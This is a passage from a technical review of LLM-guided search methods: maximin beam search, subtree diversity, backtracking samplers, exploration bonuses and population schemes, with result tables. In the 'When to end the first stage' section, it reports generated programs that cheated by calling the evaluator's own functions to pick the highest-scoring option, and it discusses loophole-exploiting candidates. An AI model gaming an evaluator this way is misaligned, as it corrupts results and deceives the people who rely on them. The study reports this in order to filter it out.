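The list q has a 1 for each partial solution the search keeps and a 0 for each it drops, so sᵀq is the total score of those it keeps. K is a table of similarities between 0 and 1, and B sets how large the evaluator's errors may be. If B is 0, the rule is ordinary guided search.

For two partial solutions with similarity k, the penalty is B√(2 + 2k). If they are identical, the penalty is 2B, because the evaluator makes the same error on both and can overrate each by up to B. If they have nothing in common, it is about 1.41B, because the method then assumes that the squares of the two errors add up to at most B². Under that limit, the sum of the errors is largest when each is B/√2.

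Suppose the candidates are two nearly identical algebraic solutions, which score 0.90 and 0.88, and a geometric solution, which scores 0.80. The search can keep two of the three, and B is 0.2.

| Pair | Total score | Similarity | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both algebraic solutions | 1.78 | 0.95 | 0.395 | 1.385 |
| Better algebraic solution and the geometric one | 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.297 | 1.403 |

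Ordinary guided search keeps both algebraic solutions. Maximin search keeps the geometric one, although this lowers the score by 0.08, and it would do the same for any B above about 0.16. If the evaluator has overrated the algebraic approach, the search still has an alternative.

The name comes from the rule's guarantee that, for every error the assumption allows, the set's true total value is at least the result in the last column. The search maximises that minimum.

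Joo and Klabjan also prove when the penalty breaks up a cluster of dead ends. Suppose the w highest-scoring partial solutions are all dead ends. The weakest has a similarity of at least α to the others, while the best good candidate has a similarity of at most β to them. The cluster is no longer the best set if the good candidate's score trails the weakest dead end's by less than

B · (w − 1)/w · (α − β)

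With B = 0.2, w = 4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the limit is 0.12. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the good candidate gets a place, because an unrelated dead end with a higher score might take it.

### The smoothness assumption

The argument assumes that the evaluator's error is *smooth*, meaning that similar candidates have similar errors. Formally, the error must belong to a family of functions defined by the similarity measure, with a size of at most B. Joo and Klabjan measure similarity using the process reward model's internal representation of each partial solution. This makes the assumption more plausible, since the model computes its score from that representation. But they rely on earlier work to justify the assumption and don't measure whether similar solutions had similar errors.

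There are exceptions in mathematics. A wrong sign can turn a good solution into a dead end while hardly changing its text. If the evaluator misses the mistake, it gives two nearly identical solutions similar scores, but the errors in those scores are very different. The penalty may then discard the correct solution as a duplicate. The evaluator may also overrate confident wording in solutions that otherwise have little in common, and choosing dissimilar solutions would not remove that error.

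The true errors are unknown during a search, so the method estimates B from how much the evaluator's scores vary within each partial solution. The guarantee holds only if that estimate is large enough.

### What maximin search achieved

The experiments used two small generators from 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. The searches kept up to 16 or 64 partial solutions. Each entry below gives the percentage of problems solved, first with ordinary guided search and then with maximin search. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition.

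| Problems | Qwen, 16 | Qwen, 64 | Phi, 16 | Phi, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.4 → 88.9 | 87.5 → 89.3 | 88.9 → 89.8 | 91.4 → 91.2 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 → 76.8 | 76.6 → 78.8 | 63.2 → 63.8 | 66.4 → 70.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.9 → 16.7 | 15.6 → 16.7 | 4.4 → 8.9 | 7.8 → 8.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 → 15.6 | 17.8 → 17.8 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 6.7 → 7.8 |

Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary guided search and the best result in 14 of 16 settings, including four ties. The average relative improvements in the table's four columns are 28, 3, 26 and 9 percent, so the reported range appears too high. The larger averages come mostly from AIME, which has only 30 problems per year. One rise there, from 4.4 to 8.9 percent, doubles the success rate but means little more than one extra problem solved. On the two larger sets, the average gain was 1.9 percentage points.

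The gain is still useful for a rule that needs no training and added only 0.27 percent to the running time with 16 partial solutions. Smaller tests on 100 problems support parts of the design. Improving the chosen set by swapping candidates one at a time raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent, so harder optimisation helped here. Accuracy fell to 74 percent when similarity depended on the length of the internal vectors as well as their direction.

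In another test, the researchers added random noise to the evaluator's scores. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, accuracy fell by 12.7 percent of its starting value under ordinary guided search and by 1.4 percent under maximin search. The exact size of these drops is doubtful because the study gives two different starting accuracies for ordinary search, 71 and 76 percent. The noise was also independent for each partial solution, but the penalty is meant for errors that similar solutions share. A better test would inflate the scores of one whole approach and check whether the alternatives survived.

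### Separate subtrees

The comparison also left out simpler ways to keep partial solutions varied. One is *diverse verifier tree search*, which Beeching, Tunstall and Rush introduced in 2024. It divides the search into subtrees at the start and selects partial solutions separately within each one. Suppose a search has 16 partial solutions and may keep four. Ordinary guided search keeps the top four, which may all share the same first step. With four subtrees of four, diverse verifier tree search keeps the best from each, so a partial solution that ranks ninth overall is kept if it ranks first in its subtree.

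Keeping separate subtrees protects candidates by where they started, much as islands do, and needs no measure of similarity. But two subtrees can still start with the same idea. Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *ETS* that ordinary guided search collapses to a few lines of reasoning even when it is allowed to keep many. They describe separate subtrees as more accurate in wide searches.

A softer rule, REBASE, gives every partial solution some continuations but gives more to those with higher scores. If two partial solutions score 0.9 and 0.5, and the search has about 16 continuations to divide between them, the settings that Hooper and colleagues used would give them 15 and 2 after rounding up. This keeps the weaker one in the search while generating little new text for it.

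Keeping many different partial solutions also takes more memory, because they share fewer earlier steps. Hooper and colleagues' method groups partial solutions by the meaning of their latest step, then rewards a selection for covering more groups and penalises it for using more memory. With a 34-billion-parameter generator and a width of 256, it solved 52.8 percent of MATH-500 problems with 1.8 times less memory than REBASE, which solved 52.0 percent. The reward for covering more groups seems to have contributed little, since the method without it had the same accuracy and still used 1.7 times less memory than REBASE.

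### Going back after a mistake

Reserved places matter most when a search can't undo its choices. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) let the search undo them. They also have a different goal, to sample from all good answers in the right proportions, so a method that returns only one kind of correct answer doesn't meet it.

They use strings of the letters a, b and c, in which c is forbidden, to show how small errors build up. A correct sampler would choose a and b equally often. If the evaluator overrates every partial string ending in a by 10 percent, a sampler that relies on it will choose a with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 52.4 percent. Over 1,000 letters, a typical string then contains about 524 a's instead of 500, and the sampled distribution overlaps the correct one by less than half.

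The VGB algorithm moves through partial answers at random and can remove the latest step as well as add one. It adds a step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the evaluator's score for the resulting partial answer. It removes the latest step with probability proportional to the evaluator's score for the current partial answer. The search therefore visits an overrated partial answer more often, but is also more likely to back out of it. These effects cancel, so the overrating doesn't change the proportions of finished answers.

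For this to work exactly, the evaluator must score finished answers correctly, and its scores for partial answers must be within a fixed factor of the true values. The number of moves the algorithm needs then grows roughly with H² for answers of H steps, or H³ when restarts count too. If the factor holds only on average and the evaluator can also misjudge finished answers, the algorithm is only guaranteed to give most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing, not necessarily in the right proportions.

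The experiments used small models and constrained tasks such as balancing brackets, not difficult mathematics. In one, a 500-million-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function. Backtracking brought the lengths of the test cases closer to the correct distribution, reducing the error from 92 to 70, but the share of distinct test cases barely changed, at 37.4 percent with backtracking and 37.0 percent without. The method corrected part of the evaluator's bias but did not clearly increase variety, and it generally required more computation.

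## Does exploring more help, and at what stage?

Reserving places protects only candidates that the generator has already proposed. Exploration changes the proposals themselves, and there are several ways to increase it.

| Method | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | The generator picks unlikely words more often | The wording may vary more than the idea |
| Proposals without parents | The prompt contains only the task | The generator falls back on its usual designs |
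| Several generators | Different models write the proposals | Models share many preferences |
| Outside search | Papers or database entries enter the prompt | It finds only published ideas |
| Restarts | The search drops its archive or hides the leading program | The new attempt may return to the same family |
| Reserved share | Part of the budget goes to neglected families | Someone has to define the families |

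All of these use evaluations that could have refined the leading candidate, so they cost something even when they work.

### Reserving a fifth of the budget

In the ten-family example, the evaluator keeps 30 percent of its favourite family's candidates and 10 percent of every other family's. Suppose the search now spreads 20 percent of each round's proposals evenly over the ten families and lets the survivors supply the other 80 percent. If x is the favourite's share of the proposals in one round, its share of the survivors is

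0.3x / (0.3x + 0.1(1 − x)) = 3x / (1 + 2x)

and its share of the next round's proposals is

x′ = 0.8 · 3x / (1 + 2x) + 0.02

where 0.02 is the favourite's own tenth of the reserve. Starting from 10 percent, the share rises to 22, 39, 54 and 64 percent over four rounds. It levels off when x′ = x, which gives 2x² − 1.44x − 0.02 = 0 and x ≈ 0.734. The other nine families divide the remaining 26.6 percent, so each keeps about 3 percent. The reserve supplies 2 of those 3 points, and the family's own survivors supply the rest.

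At 100 proposals per round, a neglected family gets about 50 proposals in ten rounds with the reserve and 28 without it. If each proposal has a 1 percent chance of being the breakthrough, the reserve raises the family's chance of producing it from 25 to about 40 percent. After 20 rounds, the chance is about 55 percent with the reserve and still 25 percent without it.

The search could instead use about the same reserve at the start, by keeping the families equal for two extra rounds and then selecting as usual. The neglected family would get about 48 proposals in ten rounds, almost as many as with the steady reserve, but 38 of them would come in the first four rounds instead of 31. Finding a breakthrough earlier leaves more time to develop it. The steady reserve is better in a long search because it keeps giving the family new proposals.

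Both versions assume that the search can direct a proposal to a chosen family. Removing the parents from a fifth of the prompts would not do this. Those proposals would be spread across families according to how often the generator produces each one by default, so a family that it almost never produces would gain almost no proposals.

### A broad first stage

The most direct evidence on early exploration comes from *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, which compared 12 simple search designs and three established systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and optimize_anything. The simple designs combined four ways of prompting for a new candidate with three ways of choosing parents, and each kept its 15 best candidates. There were five tasks:

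- packing 26 circles into a square
- finding a short route through 100 cities
- copying data cheaply between cloud providers
- scheduling a job on cheap machines that the provider may withdraw
- writing a prompt that helps a small model solve school mathematics problems

Programs computed all the scores, so the results don't depend on a learned evaluator.

The researchers compared these searches with parallel sampling, in which the generator repeatedly revises the same starting candidate without seeing its other attempts. Each task had a fixed budget of 150,000 to 2 million tokens. On every task, several simple designs beat parallel sampling, but which designs did so varied by task. Parallel sampling was typically ahead on circle packing and behind on the route task.

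Sequential search also produced less variety than parallel sampling. The average embedding distance between recent candidates was lower and fell as the runs went on. The researchers suggest that earlier candidates in the prompt reinforce one another. They did not count families, so some of the fall may reflect similar code or wording.

Rejecting near-duplicates increased variety on most tasks but did not reliably improve the results. The team tried five versions of the rule with all 12 designs. Only one of the 25 averages was visibly better than the average without rejection, with the scheduling cost falling from $91.94 to $91.68. In circle packing, the average score fell from 2.44 to between 2.04 and 2.34. The established systems produced more varied candidates than the simple designs on three tasks but had better average scores on only two, and the margins of error were wide.

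Early quality was a better predictor of the final score. Runs whose first 15 candidates had a higher median score tended to finish higher. This correlation might only mean that a good search design does well throughout, so the researchers changed the starting candidates directly. They spent part of the budget on parallel sampling and chose 15 of the resulting candidates, working down from the best and skipping any with a similarity above 0.98 to one already chosen. They spent the rest of the budget on a sequential search starting from those 15.

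On all five tasks, some split of this kind beat both purely sequential and parallel search with the same total budget. Requiring much more variety among the 15 starting candidates lowered their average quality and led to worse final results. The broad first stage therefore seems to have helped more by finding a good starting point than by preserving many alternatives.

The researchers gave the three established systems only the best candidate from the first stage. Final scores rose by 2 to 21 percent, again with the same total budget.

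### When to end the first stage

The study's stopping rule ends parallel sampling when the best score has improved by less than δ over the last N percent of the total budget. For the route task, δ was 30 units of distance, N was 10 and the budget was one million tokens, so the search switched to the second stage when the best route had shortened by less than 30 units over the last 100,000 tokens. Sampling in batches makes it possible to check this during the search.

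The rule gave a first stage of nearly the best length in most settings, including some with models the researchers had not used to set δ and N. But they chose N by looking at the progress curves for these same tasks. A new task may need different values, and nobody would have its curves in advance.

No single way of splitting the budget between separate starts and the rounds that follow each start is likely to suit every search. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) varied both numbers for three strategies on five optimisation tasks. The best split changed with the strategy, the task and the total budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one start was the best with forty.

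Early quality is also a weaker guide when choosing between generators. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 15 models, DeepSeek-V3 had the best first round but did not improve the most afterwards, although a model that starts ahead also has less room to improve.

If the evaluator is flawed, the first stage could collect programs that exploit its mistakes. In the cloud-copying task, some programs cheated by searching the running code for the evaluator's functions and using them to test several options before returning the highest-scoring one. The best legitimate programs scored about 0.010 and the cheating ones typically scored more than 0.015, so the researchers discarded every score above 0.015. Without that filter, a cheating program would have been an obvious starting point.

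In the earlier template example, 1 percent of candidates exploit a loophole and score 5. A first stage of 1,000 candidates would contain about ten of these, while on average fewer than one ordinary candidate would score above 5. Copies of the template would therefore fill about ten of the 15 starting places, unless the duplicate filter removed them.

### Adding variety in every round

Ran and colleagues tried to keep searches varied throughout in 65 runs of their molecule task, whose score depends partly on predicted protein activity. One method they tested was MCCE, a published optimiser that uses several LLMs and trains one of them during the search. The others were additions to ExLLM. The table shows how many runs had strong, limited or no established support for harmful narrowing under their three-condition test. The best known molecule scores 4.699.

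| Change | Strong | Limited | Not established | Average best score | Effective core structures at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (four models) | 16 | 3 | 1 | 4.03 | 1.9 |
| A tenth of proposals without parents | 14 | 3 | 3 | 4.05 | 2.4 |
| Literature and database search | 9 | 4 | 7 | 4.11 | 4.7 |
| Temperature of 1.3 (three models) | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4.09 | 1.8 |
| Two LLMs | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.17 | 1.3 |
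| MCCE | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4.29 | 1.7 |

The evidence still supported harmful narrowing in 73.8 percent of the 65 changed runs, including 53.8 percent where the support was strong. The figure was 95 percent for the 20 unchanged runs, so the extra variety had some benefit. But only four of the 65 changed runs scored above 4.6.

The two-LLM search combined GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older than the models in the first four rows. It averaged 4.17, no higher than the 4.19 GPT-4o reached alone. About 64 percent of its proposals were not repeats, compared with 27 percent in the unchanged search, yet its best 50 molecules had even fewer effective core structures. The generators supplied many different molecules, but selection still kept variants of one design.

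### Naming a better idea

If a search is stuck because it lacks a good idea, supplying one should help it improve. Ran and colleagues tested this by describing a design principle from a known better solution without revealing the solution. The table shows average best scores on the molecule task.

| Model | No hint | Hint after 40% of the budget | Hint from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.998 | 4.699 | 4.699 |
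| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.975 | 4.485 | 4.617 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.047 | 4.021 | 4.264 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.091 | 3.994 | 4.020 |

DeepSeek reached the best known score in every run, whether the hint came early or late. An early hint also helped GPT-5.4, but a late one did not, and Qwen did slightly worse with either. Qwen could evidently use hints on the residence network, where the evaluator computes the error exactly. There, a hint after 40 percent of the budget cut the average error by 53 percent for Qwen, 33 percent for DeepSeek and 27 percent for GPT-5.4, but did not reduce it for Sonnet.

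The team compared three levels of detail on GPU programs, which the evaluator timed. The gain is the running time without the hint divided by the time with it, averaged over matched runs, so a gain above 1 means the hint helped.

| Hint | Gain, from the start | Gain, once the search had narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| General warning to try a fundamentally different approach | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Name of the expert's approach | 0.83 | 1.01 |
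| The approach plus an outline of how to implement it | 1.07 | 0.99 |

The vaguest hint, a general warning, had the highest average gain at both stages, though it made 12 of 48 runs worse when given from the start. The two columns don't show which stage is better, because the second includes only runs in which a detector had flagged narrowing. More detailed hints could get the generator to adopt the expert's approach without enabling it to write a fast version. The general warning is also the only one of the three hints that someone could give in a real search, where nobody knows the better approach.

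### Why searches drop a new family

The first program from a new approach has to compete with a leader that the search may have refined dozens of times. The GPU runs described earlier made few further attempts at approaches that started behind. Even when an approach's first program was no more than twice as slow as the current best, the median number of further programs was only 5. Late arrival doesn't explain this, because the median was also 5 among such approaches that appeared with at least 50 attempts left. Some weak starts were worth pursuing. In one Sonnet run, the expert's approach began with a program almost four times as slow as the current best, but after 63 more programs, the run's version took 34 percent less time than the expert's own.

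A late arrival does mean that a search needs more patience. In the earlier example, family B started behind family A but overtook it after six proposals each. If B appears only after A has had 40 proposals, A has climbed from 50 towards its limit of 70, closing 5 percent of the gap each time, and already scores

70 − 20 · 0.95^40 ≈ 67.4

and B needs 12 further proposals to pass it. None of the first 11 sets a record, so a search that judges B by its early scores sees a run of failures. Exploring more doesn't solve this if every exploratory proposal is another first attempt. Some of the reserved budget has to go into improving the newcomers.

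FlashEvolve, the program search in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, has a modest safeguard of this kind. When an attempt to improve the best program fails, the next attempt on that branch starts from scratch. The prompt gives the best program's approach and score but not its code, and asks for a substantially different algorithm. The search never stops such an attempt before its third turn. Three turns would be enough to repair a crash but not enough for B.

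### Exploration bonuses

An *exploration bonus* raises the priority of options that a search has rarely tried. In the standard version, the upper confidence bound (UCB), the priority of an option is

r̄ + c √(ln N / n)

where r̄ is its average reward so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and c sets the size of the bonus. An option with 4 tries gets four times the bonus of one with 64. *Thompson sampling* instead draws a random value for each option from a normal distribution with mean r̄ and standard deviation √(Var/n), where Var is the variance of its rewards, and chooses the option with the highest draw.

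*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules in text adventure games. Its agent keeps a map of goals, such as collecting a lantern, and records which goals depend on others. Every five episodes, an LLM reads summaries of recent play and adds goals that the agent could have pursued but didn't. The table gives average game scores over the last five of 50 episodes.

| Rule for choosing the next goal | Zork1 | Pentari | Ztuu |
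|---|---|---|---|
| Best average, with occasional random choices | 48.0 | 35.0 | 1.0 |
| UCB | 59.7 | 43.0 | 12.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 73.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Thompson sampling, without adding untried goals | 65.0 | 24.0 | 5.0 |

Directing exploration towards uncertain goals worked better than choosing at random. The last row shows that a bonus is much less useful when the best option isn't on the list. In Pentari, average scores rose from 28 to 43 after the LLM added the goal of opening a chest that the agent had already passed. Li and colleagues stop the LLM from adding new goals later in the run, so the agent does most of its exploring early and then uses what it has found. The games supply exact scores, although an LLM divides the credit among goals. The comparison covers three games, and the lessons may not transfer fully to program search, where an idea has no natural list of goals.

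Thompson sampling can keep trying a family of programs whose first attempts were weak. Suppose best fit has averaged 90 over 50 packing programs, with a standard deviation of 2, and tight fit has averaged 80 over three, with a standard deviation of 15. The uncertainty in tight fit's average is 15/√3 ≈ 8.7, so its draw is the higher one about 12 percent of the time, and the search keeps trying it. But if all three tight-fit programs had crashed and scored zero, their variance would also be zero and the search would never try tight fit again. A search that uses Thompson sampling therefore needs a minimum uncertainty for new families.

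The formula for an exploration bonus can affect when exploration happens. *Ballad* (2026) chooses between several generators using a bonus of β√(ln T / n), where β sets the size of the bonus, T is the planned number of rounds and n is the number of times a generator has been tried. The standard formula uses the number of rounds so far instead of T, so the bonus for a neglected generator slowly grows. With T fixed, the bonus can only shrink as the generator is tried more, which moves exploration towards the start.

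No bonus of this kind corrects a biased evaluator. Trying a family more often makes the estimate of its average score more precise, but if the evaluator underrates the family, that average will still be too low.

### Exploring in a separate population

Exploration disrupts refinement less if each has its own population of candidates. EvoDiverse, the system in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, divides the budget between a "cold" population that strongly favours high scores and a "hot" one that favours them only slightly. When EvoDiverse selects survivors in its molecule task, a candidate scoring 0.8 has three times the weight of one scoring 0.2 in the cold population, but only 1.3 times in the hot one.

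Every five rounds, the system proposes to swap some candidates between the two. It always accepts a swap that moves a better candidate into the cold population. Otherwise, it accepts with probability

exp(−ξ (β₁ − β₂)(h₂ − h₁))

where β₁ and β₂ are the selection strengths of the cold and hot populations, h₁ and h₂ are the two candidates' errors, and ξ is a factor that the system adjusts so that neither too many nor too few swaps go through. For molecules, h = ln(1 − score). With the initial settings, the system would exchange a cold molecule scoring 0.7 for a hot one scoring 0.5 about 46 percent of the time.

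The table compares the arrangements. The molecule columns give the average predicted activity of ten good but dissimilar molecules against each of two proteins, and the last column gives the best circle-packing score.

| Arrangement | JNK3 protein | GSK3β protein | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary population | 0.66 | 0.82 | 2.499 |
| One hot population | 0.59 | 0.70 | Not tested |
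| Two isolated populations | 0.71 | 0.85 | 2.411 |
| Cold and hot populations with swaps | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.546 |

The hot population did worst on both proteins when run alone. Linking it to a cold one gave the best result for JNK3 and for circle packing, but not for GSK3β. The molecule figures are averages of only three runs. In equation discovery, where the evaluator measures the error on data, the linked populations reached the highest accuracy in all four scientific fields tested. In physics, for example, they reached 0.41, compared with 0.30 for a hot population and 0.28 for isolated ones.

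Circle packing also has an exact evaluator, but the protein activities come from a learned predictor. The researchers therefore checked the final molecules with a docking program that the search had not used. The linked populations had the best average docking score for JNK3, and the isolated ones had the best for GSK3β. Docking is also a proxy, but it makes different errors from the predictor. The method's main drawback is that each population gets only part of the budget, which may be too little in a short search.

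### Waiting until progress stalls

Some designs change how much they explore as the search goes on. *TurboEvolve* (2026) generates more candidates per call when progress stops. It argues that extra candidates are mostly redundant while the current direction still works. *ExpEvolve* (2026) makes a larger change when progress stops: an LLM looks for properties that the eight best programs share, and the search turns 90 percent of the proposals that would have followed its established ideas into random exploration. The prompts for these proposals still begin with a leading program, but the other examples come from programs that lack the shared properties.

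Restarting can help a search escape a family of similar, poor solutions. In one example from *LLM4LLM* (2026), a GPU search kept returning to programs that combined only the last steps of a computation. A version that could restart kept a short list of constraints but could change how much of the computation to combine. It combined more of the work into a single operation and cut the measured time from 8.01 to 1.42 milliseconds. This is one selected example, so it doesn't show how often restarts succeed.

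A plateau is a reasonable time to explore because refinement has stopped producing gains and the best-so-far rule preserves the leading candidate. The search loses more by exploring while a good family is still improving, which may be why the extra variety in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* sometimes lowered scores. On the cloud-copying task, the best third of runs were slightly more varied than the others early on, but they later converged too.

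A rule that triggers exploration when the score plateaus can fail if the evaluator is wrong. A search that is exploiting a loophole may keep setting record scores, so the rule would never trigger exploration. The trigger would also have to depend on a held-out score.
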